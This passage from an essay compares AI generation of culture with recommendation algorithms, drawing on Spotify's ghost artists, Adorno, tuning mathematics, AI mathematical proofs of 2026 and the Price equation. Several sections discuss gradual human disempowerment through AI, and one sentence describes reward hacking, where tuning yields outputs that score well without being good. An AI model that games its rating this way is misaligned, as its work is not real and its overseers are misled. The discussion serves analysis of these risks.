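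Culture could speed up without machine production. Firms have long used A/B tests, which compare how different versions do with different users, and Kulveit and colleagues say that these tests and recommenders have already made content more addictive. But a ranking algorithm can choose only among existing works, which people take time to write, and generators remove that bottleneck. If culture did speed up, it would be hard to tell how much was due to faster production and how much to better selection.

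The last prediction is the most serious. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the harm an ideology could do was limited by its need for enough living people to maintain it. That limit would disappear if AI systems could maintain it instead. Machines would have to store the ideology, spread it and act on it themselves, as well as produce it. If an AI wrote every pamphlet for a suicidal creed but only people could believe it and act on it, the creed would still die with its followers.

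Part of this change, the loss of a protection against harmful cultures, may come from automating labour rather than from machine production of culture. Harmful cultures also disappeared because their communities could no longer farm, trade or fight as well as others. If machines did that work, a community could survive a belief that left its people incapable, even if humans had invented and spread it. Only the content shift and the spread of easily reproduced variants depend on machines making the works.

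### Whether the danger depends on misaligned AI

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, Tom Davidson grants that culture has had to keep people economically productive and that this constraint may disappear. But he thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI (AI that does not act as people want) or end with a few people holding most of the power. He guesses that a future in which alignment works and all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

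Davidson separates the supply of culture from the demand for it. AI may produce nearly everything people watch and read, but people will decide what sells if they still own most of the wealth. Some will fall for manipulative content, as he thinks already happens on TikTok. But those who do will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy people who choose better. He adds that people can respond to a gradual problem as it develops, perhaps with the help of truthful AI advisers.

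Kulveit replied below the post that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI pursues what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he agrees that disempowerment would require misalignment. But the word often means only that an AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts tolerably well. An AI that makes addictive videos because its owner ordered them is aligned in that sense. David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, defended the same position in an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2025, arguing that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly as it was told.

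Kulveit also rejected treating supply and demand as separate. Economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but culture largely forms those preferences, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes what people will ask for. He gave the example of people in India and Pakistan who are paid small sums to run anonymous accounts that influence right-wing American debate on Twitter. He thought these accounts had even affected the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people running them.

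Davidson answered that people would own and control the AI systems that make culture, so they would still control what shapes their preferences. Another participant asked why people already produce clickbait. Companies would compete to make whatever drew the most attention, and owning shares in one would not mean that anyone had chosen the overall result. This seems the best reply to the misalignment objection, because it depends only on obedient machines and ordinary competition, both of which exist.

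People would not necessarily lose out. Another commenter recalled that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his politics, because few writers were as witty. If AI makes wit abundant, a group with one percent of the resources might produce work almost as engaging as everyone else's, and people could choose the work that served their interests. They would still have to recognize those interests, which Sahoo doubts they would. Even so, producing most of the content would not necessarily bring a matching share of influence.

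The clickbait reply also makes the danger look less new. Critics of the attention economy have long described how firms competing for attention produce results that nobody controls, and Adorno thought the culture industry trained the tastes it claimed to serve. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require misaligned AI, but mostly because it relies on mechanisms those critics already knew. In the older versions of these mechanisms, though, firms still had to hire writers, who could refuse the work or do it differently.

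## The view that generation completes what curation began

People who see continuity between recommenders and generators start from the fact that a firm that depends on writers has reason to spend less on them, whether or not it owns a machine that writes. When a streaming service turns to generated music, it keeps the same shareholders, the same need for profit and the same records of what people play and skip. Curation had already given it a large say in what people heard, but it still had to pay people for songs. Generators remove that last dependence, so on this view they complete a long effort to make culture cheap and predictable.

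The effort was already under way at Spotify, the Swedish streaming service, before generators could write a passable song. By the mid-2010s, Spotify was paying about 70 percent of its revenue to labels and publishers and had yet to make a profit. To become profitable, it could charge subscribers more, find more of them, or spend less on music.

### Music for half listening

A recommender can record skips more easily than admiration. The journalist Liz Pelly, who wrote *Mood Machine* (2025), a book about Spotify, told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that playing people music they like differs from playing them music they seem statistically unlikely to skip. Musicians who need plays therefore have a reason to write songs that listeners won't skip. In a Nialler9 podcast episode also titled *Mood Machine*, Pelly and her hosts discuss artists chasing a uniform sound known as "streambait pop".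 In *Spotify Pushes Musicians to Become “Content Creators”* (2025), Pelly says that many musicians dislike what Spotify stands for but increasingly depend on it for earnings.

Critics were calling human work algorithmic before generative AI was common. Fast Company Middle East quotes the critic Dean Kissick, who wrote in 2021 that much of culture felt "made by algorithm". These are impressions, and Adorno had complained of formulas in culture eighty years earlier, so they don't show how much recommendation algorithms changed it. Spotify's handling of its playlists is better evidence.

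Pelly (2025), in *The Ghosts in the Machine*, draws on interviews with former Spotify employees and on internal records. According to a source close to the company, its own research found that many users wanted a soundtrack for studying or dinner rather than particular artists. Pelly infers that managers saw little point in paying full royalties for music people half heard. In 2017, after at least a year of trials, managers presented editors with a programme called Perfect Fit Content, described internally as music "commissioned to fit a certain playlist/mood with improved margins". Outside production companies supplied the tracks, and a new column on the editors' dashboard showed how much each playlist used them. By 2023 such tracks filled nearly all of more than 150 playlists, including "Deep Focus" and "Cocktail Jazz".

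Some editors did not want to take part, and Spotify brought in others who minded less. Spotify denies that it encouraged staff to add these tracks, that editors were unhappy, or that it is trying to increase the tracks' share of streams. The messages Pelly saw show a team tracking that share each quarter and discussing how to raise it.

A jazz musician who made such music described the work to her. A production company sent him links to the playlists it was targeting. He wrote out similar pieces while lying on his couch, and a small group recorded them in single takes, perhaps fifteen in an hour or two. The company's representative usually advised playing more simply. The musician was doing by hand roughly what a generator does when it takes in examples and returns a variation that fits. Unlike Adorno's songwriters, who needed at least one feature to set each song apart, he was trying to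 avoid having any.

A few people could fill many playlists this way. The Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter reported that the composer Johan Röhr was behind more than 2,700 songs, released under at least 656 invented artist names and streamed about 15 billion times in total. According to Music Business Worldwide's *This ‘secret’ composer is behind 650 fake artists on Spotify*, the newspaper found his music on at least 144 of Spotify's own playlists. He had made 41 of the 270 tracks on one of them, "Stress Relief". Spotify replied that this music sits mainly in its Focus section, which limits competition with artists in traditional genres.

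People wrote and played these tracks, so if generated background music turns out cheap, bland and anonymous, that will not be a new effect of machine authorship. A change in curation had already led human musicians to produce such music. This is the best evidence for continuity, but it comes from music that people barely notice. A company might find it harder to do the same with novels, or with songs that people learn by heart.

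### From collecting data to making songs

Mark Andrejevic, a media scholar at Monash University in Australia, argues in *Automated Media* (2020) that one kind of automation tends to lead to another. He calls this the "cascading logic" of automation. Companies first automate the collection of information. This produces more than people can make sense of, so they automate the analysis too. Once software is drawing the conclusions, the next step is to let it act on them, partly because companies expect it to respond better than a person could. A music service that logs every skip will want a model to interpret the logs, and then has little reason to wait for an editor to choose the next song.

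The next step seems to be for the system to make a song when no existing one scores well enough, much as Kuaishou's does with video. Andrejevic's *Automated Media* left room for this step but did not develop it. His definition of automated media includes the "production, distribution and use of information", as quoted in Svensson's (2020) review, also titled *Automated media*. The book's opening chapter describes data about consumers flowing back into factories and advertising firms, so that automated production and automated consumption would drive each other. But Andrejevic expects AI to take over mainly the mental work of collecting, sorting and processing information to reach decisions. The chapter mentions essay-writing only in a quotation from 2018, as an example of the hype he is criticizing. The automated responses he describes are things like targeted marketing and predictive policing.

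His chapter on automated culture is also about curation. In the Finnish review *Subjektin katoamisen uhkakuvat*, Tolonen, Haara and colleagues describe its subject as profiling, echo chambers and the conditions in which people consume information. So in the book Andrejevic foresaw automated curation in detail but automated production only in outline. In a later introduction to a journal issue, Andrejevic, Fordyce and two colleagues wrote explicitly of automated systems for "producing, curating, and distributing" cultural works, and stressed continuity with older forms of bureaucratic organization.

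Another part of Andrejevic's argument supports the continuity view more strongly than the cascade does. He points out that before factories automated skilled work, employers broke it into standardized, repetitive tasks that machines could do. He expects something similar in communication, where online forms and short posts of fixed length are already easier for software to sort than essays or letters.

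Perfect Fit Content follows this pattern closely. By the time music generators improved, playlist musicians had already given up their names, their choice of style and most of their reasons to play well, so a generator had less to replace than it would have in a working jazz band. If this is typical, curation not only resembles generation but also makes creative work easier for machines to take over.

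Svensson finds the cascade too deterministic because he doubts that automating the collection and analysis of data must lead to automated decisions. In the newsrooms he studied, people negotiated over which tasks to automate and remained central to the work. Some editors at Spotify also resisted, but the company had the power to replace them. How far the cascade goes may depend on how easily the people doing the work can be replaced, which differs between a newspaper and a sleep playlist.

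### The culture industry thesis, applied to generators

In the 2024 essay *AI and The Culture Industry*, Tomasz Konicz describes the generator as the tool that commercial culture had always lacked. He argues that the industry lives by endlessly varying what already exists, so that audiences keep seeing the same society presented in new ways. Generators do this very cheaply. Other critics complain that generators have no ideas and cannot criticize anything, but Konicz considers this their competitive advantage.

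He argues that human workers always left something of themselves in the product. The monsters in a horror game, for example, raise questions about the conditions, including working conditions, that produced them. This makes workers "a potentially subversive uncertainty factor" for the industry, which also saves money by replacing them. One of his examples is an artist at a ten-person company that made mobile games. The image generator Midjourney cut the time needed to make a character from several weeks to two or three days, and the artist, who had wanted to model things himself, was left correcting its output.

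Konicz is more convincing about costs than about art. He asserts that machine-made works have no subtext, but a model trained on thousands of monsters drawn by overworked artists may well reproduce some of what those artists put into them. Konicz thinks AI lets capital finish what it began, but his argument also gives a reason to think that machine production matters in its own right. If human makers used to slip in things their employers did not want, replacing them should change the works even under the same owner and curation.

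Kofler, El Moussaoui and Jamet (2024), in *AI’s influence on the Creative and Cultural Industries*, trace a line from Muzak through streaming recommendations to generators. From the 1920s, the Muzak company recorded simple, repetitive background music for places such as lifts. Its players gave up their performance rights for a wage, which gave some of them time to compose, so dull music helped pay for adventurous music. Kofler and colleagues think generators do the opposite, because they supply the dull music without paying a player.

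Pelly's jazz musician, much like those players, pieced together a living from jobs he compared to weddings and corporate events. The history in the paper is sketchy, and its suggestion that jazz arose partly from such arrangements is speculative. Still, if background work does subsidize original music, some of the damage from losing it would appear years later, when there was less original music because musicians had lacked the time to write it. But a recommender that steers listeners to cheaper tracks can also reduce this income, so generation seems to strengthen an existing effect.

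Two other works in this tradition extend the continuity view beyond the music business to thought in general, where it is harder to test. Hayner (2025), in *Maschinendämmerung*, takes up Adorno and Horkheimer's warning that technological development could reduce rational thought to reproducing what exists. *The Man, The Artist, The Machine* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, treats the swing between hope and dread about AI as a symptom of older contradictions in how modern people relate to technology.

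Critics who blame capitalism can still see machine-made culture as a break from recommendation algorithms. *The Inversion and the Algorithmic Condition* (2024) also criticizes what it calls algorithmic capitalism, but it draws a sharp line between earlier media, which passed culture on or reproduced it, and systems that "actively generate and transform it". It argues that one sign of the change is that people increasingly cannot tell human work from machine work. Spotify's playlists weaken that point, because their listeners had already stopped noticing who made the music.

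### Performers with invented lives

Adorno expected firms to promote personalities harder, but Spotify's ghost artists, the pseudonyms of musicians like Röhr, only partly fit that forecast. One of them, Ekfat, had a biography describing a classically trained Icelandic beat maker who until 2019 had released music only on limited-edition cassettes. An editor at Dagens Nyheter told Pelly that all of it was made up. But many ghost artists had only a generic picture and no biography. The variety of names on a playlist hid how few people had made the music. The newspaper traced more than 500 "artists" to around twenty songwriters.

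Platforms may even prefer performers without personalities. *The Rise of the Anonymous Music Star*, an opinion piece about Röhr, asks whether streaming services see famous artists as a threat to their brands. A record label with a star under contract has the opposite interest. The continuity view can therefore predict either more personality or less, depending on whose profit is considered, so its proponents should specify which they expect before anyone looks at the results.

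AI performers often have public personas. In November 2026 the Sonic Intelligence Academy (SIQA), an AI-music industry body, held its first AI Music Awards in Los Angeles. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Xania Monet Wins Four at the First AI Music Awards* that the biggest winner was Monet, a fictional R&B singer. Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes Monet's lyrics and generates the music with the program Suno. Monet was the first known AI artist to debut on a Billboard radio chart, and Hallwood Media signed the project after a bidding war that reportedly reached $3 million. The hip-hop winner, Slime Dot, whose creator has not come forward, accepted by video as an avatar and reminisced about an early viral song.

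So far this is what Adorno would have expected, but the performers hid less than he thought they would need to. The awards had AI in their name. Jones appears as herself, as does Christopher "Topher" Townsend, who created the gospel singer Solomon Ray. The R&B singer Eric Bellinger performed live beside a person playing his AI character, Aries Ivory. Olivia B Moore, who beat Monet to the prize for best R&B song, fought back tears as she thanked her family, and she handed out handwritten love notes during her performance. These real people filled much of the role that Adorno had assigned to invented ones. Individuals also created several of the best-known acts, which does not match his picture of a few agencies running everything. But companies are arriving. An artist from Warner Music, one of the three major labels, spent fourteen weeks at number one on SIQA's chart, according to its *AI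 Music Intelligence Report* (2026).

SIQA also reports that 86 percent of the submissions to its charts between April and August 2026 involved meaningful human creative work. It campaigns for the acceptance of AI music, so it has a reason to stress the human contribution. That emphasis could be counted as support for Adorno, because promoters would be talking more about soul as machines do more of the playing, but his forecast would then be impossible to disprove, since invented and real biographies would both confirm it.

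Lasting success for openly labelled machine music with no face, no life story and no human creator to admire would count against the claim that listeners need a disguise. People would have to seek that music out, since plays on a sleep playlist mostly reflect a curator's choices. Failure would be harder to interpret. Romel Murphy, a music executive who took Monet to radio, told the awards audience that iHeartRadio had pulled her songs because she was AI. If stations reject labelled machine music, a small audience won't show that listeners need a disguise. A fair test would also compare machine acts with human ones in the same genre, because record companies have always sold personalities. An awards show celebrates acts that already have a persona, so it isn't evidence of how faceless acts are doing.

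### When no one benefits

Somebody stands to gain in each of these cases. Spotify pays less for background music, and Hallwood hopes to earn back what it spent on Monet. Tolonen and colleagues write that the essential questions for Andrejevic are who benefits from collecting data and who decides what to collect. Opponents of the continuity view can point to cultural changes that those questions do not help explain, such as generators overusing a phrase when no one benefits, especially if people run the generators on their own computers and sell nothing.

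Holders of the view can reply that the pursuit of profit can change culture without anyone planning it. Konicz attributes the change to capital itself rather than to any particular capitalist, and Adorno and Horkheimer thought that society as a whole drove the executives. The playlist programme had managers, but many of the people who carried it out hardly knew what they were part of. One former editor told Pelly that he did not know where the tracks came from and perhaps should have asked. The jazz musician recorded his pieces, submitted them and was unsure what happened next. Another of her sources said the managers' attitude was to keep replacing more music as long as the metrics rose. Working jazz musicians could lose their places on the playlists without anyone involved wanting that result.

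This reply explains changes that make money for someone, even if no one intended them. It can be stretched a little to explain why the phrase survives, because a company will leave a harmless verbal habit in its generator if removing it would cost more than the habit loses. But the owner's interests don't explain why the generator settled on that phrase and not another.

The two explanations also lead to different remedies. Pelly favors measures that support artists' incomes, which could reduce the streaming companies' power but would not change a generator's tendencies. If ownership matters most, a public broadcaster and an advertising company using the same generator should produce increasingly different music, because they would ask for different things and promote different results. Any odd tendencies that appeared equally in both would have to come from the generator.

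## The view that generating is itself a way of choosing

Farrell and colleagues argue that a generator's habits come largely from other people. They give the example of a job applicant who asks a chatbot for a cover letter. The chatbot connects her with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters it learned from, and with the workers who rated its drafts. If Farrell and colleagues are right, making a work with a generator has a good deal in common with finding an existing one, and the contrast between production and curation is partly false.

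### A catalogue that writes

Markets are the closest match among the older technologies that Farrell and colleagues compare with large models. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which a shopper can act on without knowing how the goods were made. The price also leaves things out, such as the carbon emissions from making the goods. Large models condense human writing and pictures in a similar way, keeping common patterns and blurring rare ones. Farrell and colleagues worry that this could make culture more uniform, a fear the sociologist Max Weber had about markets and bureaucracies. They also think people could use the models to find connections that no single person would notice.

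In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025), one of Farrell's co-authors, treats a prompt as a way of narrowing the range of likely texts, and the output as a random draw from what remains. Shalizi thinks fearing that a system like this will become an uncontrollable intelligence makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

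Farrell and Shalizi (2026) extend the account to recommenders in *AI as social technology*. A recommender matches a compressed description of a user with compressed descriptions of posts or films, and a language model is a compressed description of a body of text. Both do well on average by doing worse in rare cases, so both are likely to serve small groups and unfamiliar work badly.

An obvious objection to comparing large models to libraries is that libraries only lend books that someone wrote. Farrell and colleagues can answer that markets produce prices that nobody decided on, and they agree that large models both store and reconstruct what they summarize. But a generated song differs from a price because people may learn and imitate it, and developers may train the next model on it.

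The view also depends on a division of labour between people and machines. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, argue that culture needs imitation, which passes on what others know, and innovation, which finds new things through contact with the world. They thought large models were very good at imitation and poor at innovation. In one test, people had to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The choices were a coffee lid, which goes with coffee but doesn't help; a plant pot, which helps; and a succulent, which is irrelevant. Across such problems, children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85 percent of the time, and adults 96 percent. Language models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, were almost as good as people at identifying which objects belong together, but much worse at finding the useful one.

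Those models are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Gopnik has not given up the general position, and in July 2026 she wrote an essay called *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*.

### One formula, two sets of works

The mathematics of tuning makes the comparison with recommenders more exact. According to *Recommended Selves* (2026), a social media platform builds a feed by first removing posts that break its rules. It then cuts the remaining posts, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest the user, scores each by how engaging it is likely to be, and adjusts the order.

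A developer who tunes a generator on ratings wants high scores, but also wants the model to stay fairly close to what it was before. The usual method is to maximize the average rating minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves that this problem has exactly one best solution:

p(x) = p0(x) × exp(r(x)/b) / Z

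- x is one possible work, such as the words of a song.
- p(x) is the probability that the tuned model produces x.
- p0(x) is the probability that the model would have produced x before tuning.
- r(x) is the rating of x, in practice often a prediction of how human raters would score it.
- b is the strength of the pull back to p0. The larger it is, the less tuning changes the model.
- exp(r(x)/b) is the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power r(x)/b.
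- Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose two ballads were equally likely before tuning, and one is rated 7 and the other 6. If b is 1, the tuned model is about 2.7 times as likely to produce the better-rated ballad. If b is 0.25, it is about 55 times as likely. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) shows that as b approaches zero, the ideal tuned image generator produces only the top-rated picture. A larger b keeps more variety, but *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that it can limit improvement when the original model is weak.

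The same formula can describe a recommender if p0 gives equal weight to every work in the catalogue and zero to everything else, and r is the user's predicted response. (Feeds mostly sort works instead of drawing them at random, which corresponds to a very small b.) Recommenders and language models both start with a distribution over works and shift weight towards those that should score well. But a work that starts with zero weight stays at zero, so a recommender can never show a song that nobody has made, while a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of words.

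This supports the view that generating is a kind of choosing, but it may also make the view trivial. A novelist can be said to choose one book from all possible books, which is roughly what Calvino meant by a combinatorial game. If that counts as curation, then so does all production. The claim is more informative about p0, which developers get by fitting a model to existing human works.

Generators differ most from recommenders in p0, which favours some works over others before anyone has rated anything. If ratings are unrelated to whether a song contains a certain phrase, tuning leaves the phrase as common as it was in the untuned model. So a phrase that nobody likes or dislikes can be common in generated songs because of p0 alone. A phrase could also be common because the raters liked it, and they are not the eventual audience. If b is 0.2, a rare phrase that raises a song's rating by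 only 0.14 points becomes about twice as common. A recommender that ranks songs by listeners' responses involves neither p0 nor those raters.

Actual tuning only approximates the formula. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers ratings that mark each output as valid or invalid. Ideally, tuning would remove the original model's invalid outputs and keep the valid ones in their old proportions. But a real network may be unable to represent that distribution, and when the pull toward the original model is weak, training tends to settle on a few valid outputs. Generated culture could therefore be narrower than both its sources and the raters' tastes would suggest.

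### The best of a million songs

Generators also give curators far more works to choose from. How much that helps depends on how appeal varies between works. If it follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights fairly well, the best of 100 songs will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Having ten thousand times as many songs therefore less than doubles the best one's advantage over the mean. In terms of height, if men average 178 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7, the tallest of 100 will be about 196 centimetres and the tallest of a million about 212.

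Extra supply would matter more if extreme successes were more common than the bell curve predicts. Somebody also has to find the best song among the million, which gets harder as the number of songs grows. Still, the example suggests that adding songs of the same average quality to a catalogue will raise the quality of its best songs only slowly.

Tuning can do more than extra supply because it raises the average rating of the songs generated, which a recommender can't do for a fixed catalogue. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the formula raises the average by 1/b, or 5 when b is 0.2. A typical song from the tuned generator then scores slightly higher than the best of a million songs from the untuned one.

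This calculation assumes that the ratings measure real appeal. If their correlation with real appeal is 0.5, the top-rated song in a million will be only about 2.4 standard deviations above average in real appeal, slightly worse than the best of 100 picked with perfect judgment. The tuned generator also loses half its gain. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) addresses a worse version of this problem, called reward hacking, in which tuning produces outputs that score well without being good.

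Recommenders and tuned generators both rely on imperfect predictions. A recommender can only promote existing works that benefit from the errors, but a tuned generator can make new works that benefit from them. Clickbait writers have long done this by hand, though more slowly and with some awareness that they were doing it.

### When the feed makes the item

Feeds that generate an item for each viewer combine the two mechanisms. The rating in the formula then depends on both the viewer and the work, and it is based on what viewers do.

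Kuaishou's system, which Cheng and colleagues describe, is the best practical example of generating as choosing. It shows how small the technical step from recommending videos to generating them can be. The system represents every video by two sets of codes, one for content, such as people and topics, and one for creative qualities, such as rhythm and atmosphere. It uses a viewer's history to predict the codes of a video that the viewer would like. Earlier systems used such codes to look up existing videos. Kuaishou's system passes them to a language model, which writes instructions for each shot, and software agents then plan the pictures, add sound and apply effects. Kuaishou uses viewers' responses to tune the system.

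The codes don't specify every detail, though. They may specify a lively video about shoes but not how the camera moves. The model that fills in such details learned from scripts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about existing videos, so some of Gemini's tendencies may reach viewers who never showed a liking for them.

To save money, Kuaishou also stores finished videos under their codes, so it does not have to make a new one for every request. Part of the feed is then a catalogue again, but of videos the platform made for predicted tastes.

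Farrell and Shalizi point out that large language models are so expensive to train that developers update them at long intervals, while platforms can revise their recommenders quickly. Tuning a generator on viewers' responses narrows this difference in speed. A platform could then adapt what it makes almost as readily as it now adapts what it shows, without waiting for songwriters or video makers to notice that its recommendation rules have changed.

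### Go, mathematics and recombination

If generators only rearranged human work, it would be easier to treat them as an elaborate catalogue. Han and colleagues contrast the avocado-shaped chair, a new combination of familiar ideas, with AlphaGo's move 37, which they call "alien" to human culture. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, so it is a counterexample to the general claim that AI can only recombine human work. Farrell and colleagues' argument is unaffected because it concerns models fitted to human culture.

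Mathematics is a harder case for them, because the systems that produced the proofs of 2026 are language models. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. The disproof was a valuable kind of recombination, much like what Farrell and colleagues had hoped for when they wrote that models might reveal unprecedented connections.

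The October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to describe that way. The conjecture is, roughly, that some problems about meeting many constraints at once are extremely hard even if a poor approximation will do. Proofs in this area often use a code, which stores information redundantly so that a checker can catch errors by looking in a few places. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes text messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the AI proof creates a completely new code by a strange recursive construction. She called it "some alien craziness", different from the codes she named for comparison.

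She also complained that the paper mentioned earlier works without explaining why they applied, so the proof also drew on the human literature. People were still making progress themselves. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), rumours of the AI proof led three computer scientists to rush out a milestone result.

In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The title of Aaronson's (2026) post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, uses a dismissive term for language models that dates from 2021. Three days after that post, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP differ, resolving an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*,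 notes that the two proofs give different lower bounds.

The mathematician Nestor Guillen had prepared a defence of the cultural-technology view before most of this happened. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026), he argues that mathematicians should take communal pride in a new idea from a language model, since the model learned from their community. He felt vindicated in September, when Tristan Buckmaster announced a breakthrough on the equations of fluid flow and gave considerable credit to earlier ideas by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

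Guillen's argument shows that the machines depended on human mathematics, but human mathematicians depend on it too. The claim that language models only recombine now looks false, unless recombination includes any new arrangement of known definitions. In that case, most human mathematics is recombination too. In 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that AI systems were "very far" from people's ability to discover truths, and that making large models bigger would not turn them into intelligent agents. In mathematics, at least, AI systems have turned out to be much closer to that ability than Farrell and colleagues thought.

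These proofs are also hard to describe as choices from a range of possible works. If a proof has 1,000 steps and the untuned model would get each one right half the time, its chance of writing the whole proof in one attempt is about 1 in 10^301. Nobody could find the proof by generating texts and throwing away the bad ones. The system has to try steps, check them and build on those that work, which is much closer to what Yiu and colleagues meant by innovation than to consulting a library.

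Passing a discovery on is a separate problem from making it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that knowledge accumulates in a culture only if someone can explain new solutions as well as find them. When Aaronson wrote in October, humans appeared to have understood almost none of the 372 results that OpenAI had just released. Moshkovitz needed an AI model to piece together claims scattered through the Unique Games paper. In 2023, Yiu and colleagues had expected people to innovate and machines to pass the results on, but here a machine made the discovery and people needed a machine's help to learn from it.

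### Where nobody can check the answer

András Juhász of Oxford University writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that pure mathematics is on the borderline of science and art, and that people developed large parts of it because they found it beautiful. But the famous proofs of 2026 answered questions that people had already posed, which Aaronson calls "crisply-stated problems". Solving them does not show that a model can tell which questions are worth asking, the part of mathematics that depends most on taste.

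No program can check whether a song is good the way a proof checker can check a proof, so the ratings have to come from people or from predictions about them. Farrell and Shalizi mention researchers at Netflix who tried to train generative systems to make "good art" by maximizing hours of engagement. Viewing time is easy to count, but a film that someone watches once and remembers for years may score lower than a series they watch over many evenings. Ratings can also discourage novelty, because audiences sometimes dislike a new style before they learn to enjoy it, and a model tuned on their first reactions would produce less of it.

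That doesn't limit machines to familiar art. Shalizi describes a hobbyist who built a custom model to make images of a fantasy world, gave it a large invented vocabulary, and by 2025 was training it almost entirely on its own earlier output. Shalizi called this nearly the only artistically interesting AI image-making he had seen, and thought the model itself was in many ways the artwork. The hobbyist had deliberately moved the model away from ordinary human pictures, so the novelty depended on a person with an aim, though it didn't require a checkable answer.

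Ratings also cannot test values independently, because a rating already expresses somebody's values. In a related point about government, Farrell and Shalizi say that an official who must choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help cannot look up the correct trade-off, and that no optimization procedure will supply it. Similarly, if a chatbot offered an original argument that grown children owe their parents less than most people think, no test like those in Go or mathematics could show that it had improved on human morality.

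Moral ideas have never had to be checked against a correct answer to spread. The lack of a checkable answer makes it harder to claim that machines will discover better values, but they can still change the values people have if people find a chatbot's argument persuasive or hear it often enough to start repeating it.

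## Can machine production change culture when the choosing stays the same?

A chatbot's argument about what children owe their parents could spread because people find it convincing, or because the chatbot keeps including it in its answers whether or not anyone likes it. An equation from evolutionary biology separates these two causes, and several experiments measure the effect of the second when the first is absent.

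### The Price equation

George Price devised the equation around 1970 to describe biological evolution. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, applies it to songs. For stories, it is:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × Δz)/W

- z is a story's value on some trait, such as 1 for a happy ending and 0 for a sad one.
- w is how often people or machines copy or retell the story.
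- W is the average of w over all the stories.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z. It is positive if stories with a higher z get more retellings, and negative if they get fewer.
- Δz is the difference between a story and its retellings.
- E means the average over all the stories.

The first term is selection, the effect of some stories getting more retellings than others. The second is production bias, the effect of retellings that differ from their originals in a consistent direction. The equation divides a change that has already happened into these two parts. *Price's equation made clear* explains that the equation is true by definition, so it cannot predict next year's stories.

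Suppose that half the stories in a culture are type A, in which the heroine gets home, and half are type B, in which she doesn't. A generator does all the retelling. It retells A unchanged, but in 10 percent of its retellings of B the heroine gets home after all. If audiences pass on both types equally, selection is zero and production bias in the first round is half of 10 percent, or 0.05. A's share rises to 55 percent after one round and about 83 percent after ten.

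If audiences prefer sad endings and pass A on 20 percent less often than B, then w is 0.8 for A and 1 for B, and W is 0.9. Selection is −0.05/0.9 and production bias is 0.05/0.9, so the mix stays at half and half. If audiences pass A on only 10 percent less often, B slowly disappears even though they still prefer it. A outnumbers B by two to one after nine rounds and by eleven to one after ninety.

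Audiences with a stronger preference for B keep more of it. If they pass A on half as often as B, A's share falls to a fifth and stays there. In this example, A takes over completely only if the audience's bias against it is no larger than the generator's bias towards it. But even a strong preference doesn't eliminate A, because the generator keeps making more.

Human retellers can have the same effect. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner copying five singers from the generation before. In one version, singers with elaborate songs attracted the most learners, but the songs still became simpler because learners forgot some of the surprising notes and replaced them with more obvious ones. The graph looked almost the same when learners preferred simple songs and when they had no preference. So if happy endings spread on a real platform, we can't tell from the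 trend alone whether the ranking or the generator is responsible.

A recommender passes on works unchanged, so the second term is zero for a recommender alone. It usually isn't zero for retellers, whether human or machine. Production bias is therefore as old as storytelling, and a generator could bring something new only through the direction of its bias or its size, averaged over all retellings. When a thousand writers each change stories to suit themselves, many of the changes cancel out, but even a slight habit adds up when one generator does the retelling for a thousand people.

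The equation is hard to apply to a real platform for two reasons. First, writers who learn that happy endings rank higher will write more of them, and this change appears in the production term even though curation caused it. Second, the equation requires knowing which works descend from which. Nettle quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that "if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all". A song from a generator trained on millions of songs is an extreme case. Laboratory chains avoid most of these problems because each text has one parent and no ranking offers a reward.

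### Cultural attractors

Biologists can usually ignore the second term, because DNA copies itself faithfully and mutations aren't biased towards what is useful. The anthropologist Dan Sperber thought culture works differently. In his theory of cultural attraction, which Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) describe in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, transmission changes ideas in non-random ways. Over many retellings, different versions drift towards the same stable forms, called attractors. In the example above, the happy ending is an attractor, because the generator moves stories towards it and then leaves them there.

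When people retell material, they tend strongly to change it toward certain forms, called attractors. According to Nettle, when people in laboratory experiments pass stories and other material along a chain, the result often bears little relation to the original after a few retellings. The changes are systematic, and can turn irregular material into regular grammar or familiar musical rhythms even when nobody chooses among versions.

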